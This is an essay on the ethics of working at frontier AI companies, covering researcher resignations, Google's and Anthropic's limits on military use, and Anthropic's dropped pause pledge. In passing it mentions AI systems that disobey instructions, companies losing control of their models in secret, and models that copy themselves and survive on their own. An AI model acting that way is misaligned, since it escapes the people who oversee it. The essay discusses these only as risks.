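In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a former Médecins Sans Frontières doctor, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin argue that an accomplice knowingly contributes to a wrong that somebody else commits, and needn't want it to happen. They say a contribution counts if it could realistically have been essential to the wrong, even if a substitute was in fact available. How much blame the accomplice deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they helped, how central their help was, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

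Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as one consideration among several, so other considerations can outweigh it. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies fed refugees in camps across the border. The killers controlled the camps and took some of the food. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, but other agencies stayed because refugees would otherwise have gone hungry. An agency that stayed might have done the right thing and still have helped the killers. It therefore had a duty to limit that help, and to leave if the harm came to outweigh the good.

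Complicity requires a wrong, so if Anthropic is justified in building frontier models, its staff are not complicit by helping. If it isn't justified, a safety researcher there is in roughly the same position as the aid workers, and a researcher who makes the models more capable is in a worse one.

### One arrival and two departures

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and wrote some of the best-known analyses of how AI might seize power. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Before starting, he explained his decision and his concerns about the company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic might well play an important part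 in destroying it. He also thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

Carlsmith didn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence could justify building it, given what people now know about safety. In his view, the only viable justifications "appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways". He added that people can use this reasoning badly, for instance when their real motive is to join in the excitement.

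He joined because he thought he was unusually well suited to the job and wanted to see up close what he had been writing about from a distance. He believed that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. But he said the question wasn't decisive as long as his *own* work there did good, though he added in a footnote that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is doing, and needs particular reasons to think their case is different.

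Carlsmith conceded a good deal to the people who thought he shouldn't go:

- Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions won't help much.
- Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. He was "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to them.
- His salary, his shares and his new colleagues could distort his judgement.
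- The public might take his arrival as an endorsement.
- A company can restrict what its staff say. He had agreed that Anthropic would approve what he wrote about his work there, and that he could otherwise write freely on his own behalf.

One reader commented that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". The same reader made the better point that Carlsmith could have campaigned for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith had already responded to part of this by arguing that companies can themselves promote restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger. But he chose not to explain how he had compared the job with other work, so outsiders can't judge how well he meets the test of alternatives.

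Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the outside evaluator METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel that they must either stop, and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and "risk participating in enormous harm". Benton himself left because he believed a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he doubted that governments would find the will to restrain AI while no one outside could see the frontier. He wanted to show that independent checks are possible, which an employee of the company can't do.

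Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. His job had been to make models more capable, so he couldn't point to safety work that would offset it. In his resignation thread, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He objected that hurrying through alignment would take "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". This is the "only way" condition from the law of necessity. Coxon thought there was a better way, because agreements between American companies had become more realistic since the attack on Hugging Face. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's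 happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This makes him a more credible witness but doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, takes a similar view of the danger but stayed, so the two men disagree mainly about how to respond to it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes Hubinger as saying that the company is trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

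### Bengio's call, and the reply to it

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, asked researchers to follow those who had left. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had spent years believing whatever allowed him to continue the work he loved. He granted that there are "real reasons" to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes gives way to making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected each American company's claim that it must get there first because only it will behave well.

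Bengio has an interest too, since he was recruiting. He runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it lacks "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just given it more than $200 million. But his case is also stronger because he can offer safety researchers paid work on the same problem.

Carlsmith had published the fullest answer to Bengio eleven months earlier. Carlsmith argued that slowing down gives people time, and that somebody has to use that time to learn how to make frontier systems safe. Companies are also unusually well placed for some work, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and publishing the results. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had replied more briefly along these lines in the comments on *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, saying that such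 a job can be the best step for some people. Much of this view rests on the point about information and resources, which Bengio concedes. The remaining disagreement is about how much an insider can change and what the company gets in return.

Some evidence suggests that insiders can change things. In July 2026, staff at several companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research. A copy of the signatures made on 28 July lists 1,134 people, including 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026). Fortune (2026) later put the total above 1,300 and reported that both companies had taken steps to pause some training, partly in response to such concerns. By September, Amodei had used the word "pace" in the title of an essay.

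OpenAI dismissed the person credited with introducing that word in October. Jasmine Wang and two other safety researchers, Korbak and Balesni, wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their abrupt firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI told the Associated Press that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns". Whichever account is right, an insider has influence only as long as the employer allows it. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese summary of *New York Magazine* interviews with eight former staff of AI companies, reports complaints that managers listened carefully and promised changes but didn't make them. People who have quit are more likely than others to have had that experience.

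People who leave can have influence too. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that grew when chief executives called for a slowdown. His colleague Samuel Marks, who stayed, publicly recommended the thread and added commercial incentives to the list of reasons developers carry on. But the fiftieth such resignation would get far less attention than Coxon's. People also listened to him because he had spent three years doing the work, and someone who had quietly turned the job down in 2023 would have had no such audience.

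A safety researcher's value to the company is harder to measure. The company gets their labour, and if Bengio is right, some of it speeds up the next release. It also gets their reputation, which helps it hire other people and reassure the public. Carlsmith tried to limit the reputational benefit by publishing his disagreements, but many more people will know that he works at Anthropic than will read his post. Bengio's argument is strongest for people whose main contribution is their reputation.

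The case for leaving is weaker for employees who would see a disaster coming. If Benton is right that a company could lose control of its AI in secret, employees may be the only witnesses, and the public would be worse off if everyone with a conscience had left. This is a reason to stay for those who are senior enough to learn of the danger and willing to speak up about it. Embedded evaluators from METR could weaken this reason.

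### Jobs that nobody should take

None of this deals with Williams's worry that some work is wrong for a person to do, whatever its overall consequences. Carlsmith takes the worry seriously, writing that even if working for a harmful institution has good effects, whether it is permissible is a further question. He doesn't argue the point at length, and relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are right to be there. Bengio comes closer to an absolute rule when he writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, that would make it hard to justify building any powerful AI, including LawZero's, unless its developer could show that it carried no risk of catastrophe.

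Medicine has a rule of this sort. Since 1975 the World Medical Association has forbidden doctors to take part in torture or be present at it, although a doctor in the room might sometimes keep a prisoner alive. Lepora herself has questioned how strictly the rule should apply. In a 2011 article with the bioethicist Joseph Millum, she argued that a doctor may sometimes be right to treat a prisoner between torture sessions if the prisoner wants it, even though the doctor is then complicit in the torture.

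The medical rule also directly undermines the replaceability argument. A torturer can't tell one doctor that another will do it if the whole profession refuses and expels members who don't. AI researchers have no professional body that could expel anyone, and they disagree about which work would justify expulsion. Training a system to improve itself without human supervision might qualify, since Coxon, Benton and Carlsmith all fear what it could lead to. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked their employers for the means to slow down. If the 863 signatories from Anthropic and OpenAI had also said that they would refuse a specific kind of work as soon as their counterparts at the other company did, it would have been much harder for either company to tell any of them that somebody else would do it.

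## Limits on military use at Google and Anthropic: commitments and promises

In 2018 Google's staff persuaded the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking for a clear policy that Google would never build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published a set of AI Principles on 7 June, which included a list of applications that Google "will not pursue".

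The list included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Pichai said that Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Companies that build dangerous technology often give assurances of this kind, and the necessity argument depends on them. A careful builder is better than a careless rival only if it also behaves better once it has the technology. Outsiders therefore need to know how binding these assurances are.

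Google's commitment lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 the company replaced its principles with a version that no longer listed uses it ruled out. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead. They didn't discuss weapons. Google was now citing national rivalry to explain why it needed fewer restrictions.

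### Google's agreements with the Pentagon

Five months later the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By the following spring, three million Pentagon staff could use Google's Gemini models on unclassified systems. Google confirmed on 28 April 2026 that it had also agreed to classified use for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter the day before asking Pichai to refuse.

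The contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". But Tom's Hardware reports that the contract also denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions, and requires the company to help change its safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

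Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, called Google's terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". That seems right about the reported wording, because "should not" usually expresses a hope, and lawyers write "shall not" to forbid something. Turner left the company and in July published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an account of trying to stop the deal. He reports that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed", which can be true only if he meant the 2025 version.

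Staff had much less influence than in 2018. Google told them in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Fortune (2026) points out that Google could now say that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that refusing them was risky. This is the replaceability argument again, and Google had plenty of evidence for it.

Google has still turned down some military work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. No public list of prohibited uses required it to withdraw, and it could reverse the decision at any time without telling anyone.

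### Three kinds of undertaking

Whether Google was free to drop its list depends on what kind of undertaking the list was. If it was a promise, Google was not free to drop it. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a promise gives the person who receives it temporary authority over what the promiser does. In an example by David Owens, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), someone who promises you a lift home gives you the right to require it, and only you can release them from the promise.

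Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, argues that besides promises, people make a looser kind of undertaking, which he calls a commitment. It creates a real obligation to somebody else, but the person who made it can end it. He compares the obligation to a lock. The recipient of a promise holds the only key, while each side of a commitment has one. For example, a new member of a political party takes on a duty not to plot with its opponents, and can end it by resigning.

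Companies use the word "commitment" loosely, but Molina uses it more strictly. In his sense, a commitment binds only once the other side accepts it, as many philosophers think a promise does. While it lasts, the recipient may demand performance and blame the maker for a breach, and only the recipient may forgive one. The maker can end the commitment, but only openly. A private change of mind isn't enough, so a party member who helps the opposition on Monday and resigns on Tuesday has still breached the commitment.

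Even a properly announced release from a commitment can wrong somebody. A member who defects mid-campaign no longer has the duty, but former colleagues can reasonably resent the defection and demand an explanation.

A resolution is weaker than a commitment or a promise because the person who makes it owes it to nobody else. Someone who resolves to quit smoking and then lights a cigarette may be foolish, but they haven't broken their word to anyone. As far as outsiders can tell, Google's decision to leave the drone competition was a resolution.

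Thomas Hobbes gave the classic reason for doubting that people can bind themselves. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release. He was explaining why a sovereign is not subject to his own laws, but the remark also fits resolutions well. His reason seems to apply to commitments too, since whoever makes a commitment can release themselves from it. Molina would answer that an obligation is still an obligation even if its maker can end it. It may last only until the maker declares it over, but that means a company has to change its policy in public, where staff and customers can react.

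Bernard Williams, who invented George the chemist, wrote that once someone is under a moral obligation "there is no escaping it". If he was right, Molina's commitments aren't obligations. Molina replies that the structure of an obligation should follow its purpose. Membership of a party is valuable partly because people choose to stay, so members must be able to leave. But he adds that a duty not to injure people would be pointless if those who had it could cancel it.

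A limit on weapons is meant to protect the people the weapons would injure, and those people gain nothing from the company's freedom to drop it. Molina's reasoning therefore implies that such a limit should work like a promise, even if the company offered only a commitment.

Google's list was probably a commitment to its staff. They had asked for a policy, the company gave them one, and many stayed. But Google had also said that the list "may evolve", so it had reserved the right to change it. For people living where the weapons might be used, who had no part in the exchange, the list was closer to a resolution. If so, Google broke no obligation by changing its principles in 2025. But it owed an explanation to the staff who had relied on the old ones, and the explanation it gave, a paragraph about global competition that didn't mention weapons, was poor.

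### How much weight to give a commitment

The obvious weakness of a company's commitment not to misuse a technology is that the company can withdraw it. A company can't withdraw a promise, but promises and commitments share other weaknesses, so persuading companies to promise would solve only part of the problem.

A commitment may add nothing to its maker's existing duties. Google's 2018 list ruled out technologies whose purpose contravenes international law, which Google already had a duty not to make. A promise not to break the law likewise adds no new duty, although it gives the person it was made to a reason to complain if it is broken. The item on weapons went further, because making weapons is usually legal. Google's 2025 principles dropped that item but kept a reference to international law.

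A company's commitment also covers only its own conduct. Google can decide not to build weapons, but its decision doesn't bind a thief who steals a model or a rival that copies it, and a government may be able to take what a company won't sell. Promises have the same limit, unless the company promises to prevent misuse by others, for example by securing its models against theft. When a new chief executive takes over, however, the company remains bound by its promises, while the new chief executive can revoke its commitments.

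Rivalry creates the most serious problem for the necessity argument. A company that builds AI because its rivals are worse offers limits to show that it is better. When competition intensifies, the same reasoning justifies dropping any limit that slows the company down or loses it business. The limits are therefore weakest under strong competition, which is when the company meant them to reassure people. By 2018 China had already published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so global competition would not have surprised Google.

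A promise is more reliable here than a commitment, though rivalry may still tempt a company to break its word, and a grave enough emergency could justify doing so as the lesser evil. But the company remains obligated even when it finds a reason against keeping the promise, so it must either ask to be released or break the promise and answer for it.

### In defence of commitments

Defenders of commitments can say that a commitment is evidence of what a company intends, and better evidence when it is expensive to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that half of AI companies care about limits on military use for their own sake. Publishing a limit costs nothing, so 90% of the companies that care do it, and so do 80% of the others. Learning that a company has published a limit should then raise the estimated chance that it cares from 50% to only 53%.

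Suppose a government threatens to ruin any company that keeps its limit. If 60% of the companies that care refuse to give way, and only 5% of the indifferent ones do, a refusal raises the chance that a company cares to 92%. Some indifferent companies might refuse in order to win admiration. If 20% of indifferent companies refuse, the chance is 75%, and a refusal is still far more informative than a published list.

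A company can also adapt a commitment to events that nobody foresaw. If it had promised in 2018 never to work on weapons, it might have been unable to help Ukraine defend its cities against drones, however many of its staff wanted to. Someone has to release a company from a promise, and it isn't obvious who could do so on behalf of everyone a weapon might hurt. This is a good reason to leave some way out, but not to let the company alone decide when to use it.

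Finally, a company can start with a commitment and strengthen it later. It could sign a contract with an independent foundation that requires it to pay heavy damages if it supplies weapons. Legislators could turn a common practice into a statute, and governments could put it in a treaty. Molina suggests that contract law enforces only undertakings that give the recipient authority over what the maker does. If he is right, a company that wants a court to enforce its commitment must first give up the power to release itself from it.

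### France's nuclear tests

A public declaration can bind whoever makes it, even without a contract. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over the atmospheric nuclear tests it had been conducting in the South Pacific since 1966. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings, and continued testing after the judges asked it to stop dropping fallout on its neighbours. In 1974, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and his ministers said publicly several times that the atmospheric tests that year would be the last.

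In December 1974 the court decided, by nine votes to six, that these statements legally bound France, so the dispute was over. The judges held that a state's public declaration is binding if the state intends it to be, even if no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. They also held that France had not kept "an arbitrary power of reconsideration", meaning it couldn't simply change its mind.

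France's undertaking therefore fits none of the three kinds exactly.

| | Owed to someone else? | Must they accept it? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | No | No | The maker |
| Commitment | Yes | Yes | Either side |
| Promise | Yes | Yes, on many accounts | Only the recipient |
| France's declarations | Yes, to other states generally | No | Not France at will |

Molina allows for something similar at the end of his article, where he wonders whether there are voluntary obligations that neither side can cancel. His example is becoming a citizen of a new country.

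The Nuclear Tests cases show that calling a commitment "only a public statement" does not always excuse breaking it. But critics have long suspected that the judges read more into France's statements than France had meant, to avoid ruling on whether the tests were legal. France could also keep its word fairly easily, since it could go on testing underground. When President Jacques Chirac announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case. The judges refused because the 1974 decision concerned only atmospheric tests. France has never resumed those, so it has kept to the wording of its declarations.

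In 2006 the International Law Commission listed three factors for judging whether a state's withdrawal of a declaration is arbitrary: whether the state had said when it might withdraw, whether others had relied on the declaration, and whether circumstances had fundamentally changed. Google could have made a case on at least the first and last. But Google could decide for itself whether its reasons were good enough, whereas a state in France's position may have to persuade a court. Lord Coleridge's question about who is to judge necessity applies to ending an undertaking as much as to the decision to build.

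The rule covers states, and no international court hears complaints about companies. A company can be liable for misleading the public if its statement was false at the time, but that is little help against a company that meant what it said in 2018 and changed its mind in 2025.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. Anthropic let them use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always prohibited two uses, "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

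In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Amodei explained by email that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, American agencies can already buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and AI could combine them into profiles of almost everyone.

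Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger and as essential to national security.

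Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors not to do any business with Anthropic.

The dispute involved two undertakings. In the contracts, the customer's side had agreed not to use Claude in certain ways. This worked like a promise that only Anthropic could waive, and the Pentagon was asking it to do so. To the public, Anthropic had at most made a commitment, which it could have ended by announcing new terms. Anthropic declined to waive the contractual limits or end its public commitment.

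The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how a country fights, because voters can remove a president but not a software supplier. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which sides with the government, makes a more practical point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

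This worry is reasonable, because a company that can loosen its limits whenever it likes can also tighten them, and a commander planning next year's operations needs to know what the software will be allowed to do. But it is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. Amodei had offered to help it switch, and nobody in the case disputed its right to do so. The lawsuits are about whether the Pentagon could also punish Anthropic.

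The Pentagon also said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and didn't want autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The statement about surveillance refers to an existing duty, while the one about weapons only expresses an intention. If both were reliable, Anthropic's terms wouldn't have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do, so either the terms did add a restriction or the Pentagon objected on principle to a supplier setting terms. Hegseth's complaint about a veto suggests that principle was a large part of the objection.

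### The rulings of August and September

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. The government first warned that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a war. By August it had largely abandoned this argument, because Anthropic had shown that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

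Lin also quoted an email to Amodei from Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, Michael wrote of their contract talks, "I think we are very close here". His willingness to negotiate suggests that he did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. It held by two votes to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had stressed that the model is unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's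 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

The government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other models of its kind, so unpredictability can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in particular, which leaves distrust as the reason. The judges in Washington were more willing than Lin to let the Pentagon decide whom to trust. When they refused in April to suspend the exclusion, they contrasted the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company with the danger of managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

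For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, while Lin's ruling sets aside the broader measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The judges had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that they would probably agree to rehear it. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

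### The price of refusing

Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking, because Hegseth had told it two days before it refused. It later estimated in court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it because they were worried about being associated with it. Lin's order in March limited the damage, and in November investors were keen to buy the company's shares. But the refusal is still evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic expected to lose a great deal when it made the decision.

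Anthropic's refusal is much better evidence than Google's list was. When Google set its limits in 2018, its staff wanted them and one contract was at stake. Anthropic kept its limits while a government was threatening its whole business. It may have hoped that customers and recruits would admire it, but a company that cared only about money would probably not have taken that risk.

The evidence concerns these two limits, however, and is a poor guide to the company's other commitments. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally. Its limit on autonomous weapons may not last either. Amodei wrote that some uses are outside what "today's technology can safely and reliably do", and this reason will weaken as the technology improves. Michael also testified that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon phoned to ask permission. The objection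 to mass surveillance is more durable, because better AI makes surveillance more dangerous.

Anthropic's rivals did not follow its example, which counts against the theory of a race to the top. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreed to provide AI for classified networks. The Pentagon can now ask several suppliers for a model to use in surveillance or autonomous weapons.

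Anthropic's refusal did have some influence. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, and the lawsuits publicised a negotiation that would otherwise have stayed mostly private. Anthropic's position at the frontier probably helped. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and officials kept discussing the Mythos model with Anthropic while the government was defending the ban in court. A weaker company could have refused without anyone noticing. This counts in favour of Anthropic's strategy, although the Pentagon still didn't accept the limits.

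Even while the contracts lasted, Anthropic could not make sure the Pentagon respected their limits. According to Lin, the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. If an official had used Claude to monitor Americans on a large scale, Anthropic might never have found out.

A statute could do more, especially if it gave inspectors access to the records. Axios warned in April that contracts with the Pentagon would remain open to loopholes without new laws, but Congress had stalled. Hegseth says the law, rather than suppliers, should limit the armed forces. Anthropic complains that the law on surveillance is out of date. Congress could address both concerns by writing the two limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

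## Anthropic's pledge to pause: commitment or promise?

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety pledge because of its rivals. The pledge, made in 2023, was to stop developing more capable models whenever the company couldn't put the necessary safety measures in place in time. Within three days of withdrawing it, Anthropic defied the US government by keeping two other limits.

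### What the 2023 policy required

The pledge was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Each level required stricter protection against theft and misuse than the one below.

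Anthropic pledged to test a model every three months, and whenever the effective computing power behind it had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning before the model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the protections for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop training and work out how dangerous the model was. If the test had been too cautious, the company could write a better one and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until the protections against theft were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic had to lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them. The company also pledged to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

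In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

Anthropic also reserved the right to change the policy. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. The company expected most changes to be incremental. It could imagine loosening the policy substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments.

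Anthropic stressed the pledge more than the right to revise it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and that the pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

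Some Anthropic staff went further. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions "are very clear" and objected to "exceedingly lazy takes". He seems to have meant it, since he also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast. The image comes from Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

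### What version 3 changed

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry measures, which include security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic kept every protection it already had. It gave up the duty to stop if it couldn't provide the stronger protections that future models would need.

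Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company says are not "hard commitments", though it will publicly grade itself on them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous its models are and why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic decides that AI is imposing a high risk on the world but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to seek regulation. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

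Anthropic still says it would delay in some circumstances. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes three, and the last row of this table shows what they leave out. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
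| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is level or close behind | Nothing |

The last row describes an ordinary race, in which the 2023 policy would have required a pause. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it may pause in other cases too, and it now says it "would strongly consider" doing so. The six-week delay Amodei announced in November looks like such a decision.

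The definition of "highly capable" may soon become very important. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which sounds close to the threshold. But METR measured well-specified tasks, whereas the policy compares progress in overall capability with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies, and it has rewritten the definition twice since February.

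### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is that a company pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one company paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. This is the necessity argument, now used to justify dropping a safeguard rather than building the technology. The 2023 footnote had ruled out similar reasoning.

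The argument does only moderately well on the six tests. On threat, Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", though it thought it likely would. On alternatives, Williams and Freund accept that dropping the pledge openly was better than keeping one that Anthropic wouldn't honour. But they also think Anthropic could have committed to more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability. On its own contribution to the situation, Anthropic says the pace of development prevents it from pausing, but it is one of the companies setting that pace.

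The duration test now counts against leaving the policy as it is. In February, Anthropic (2026) gave "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of its reasons for the change. Since then, its main rivals have begun to work with it on safety and have agreed to hire outside auditors. That is far from an agreement to pause, but it is a good reason to reconsider a pledge that Anthropic dropped because nobody else would cooperate.

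Reasoning about one company's share of the risk also has the same weakness as the replaceability argument. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully report that it adds nothing, although together they created all the danger.

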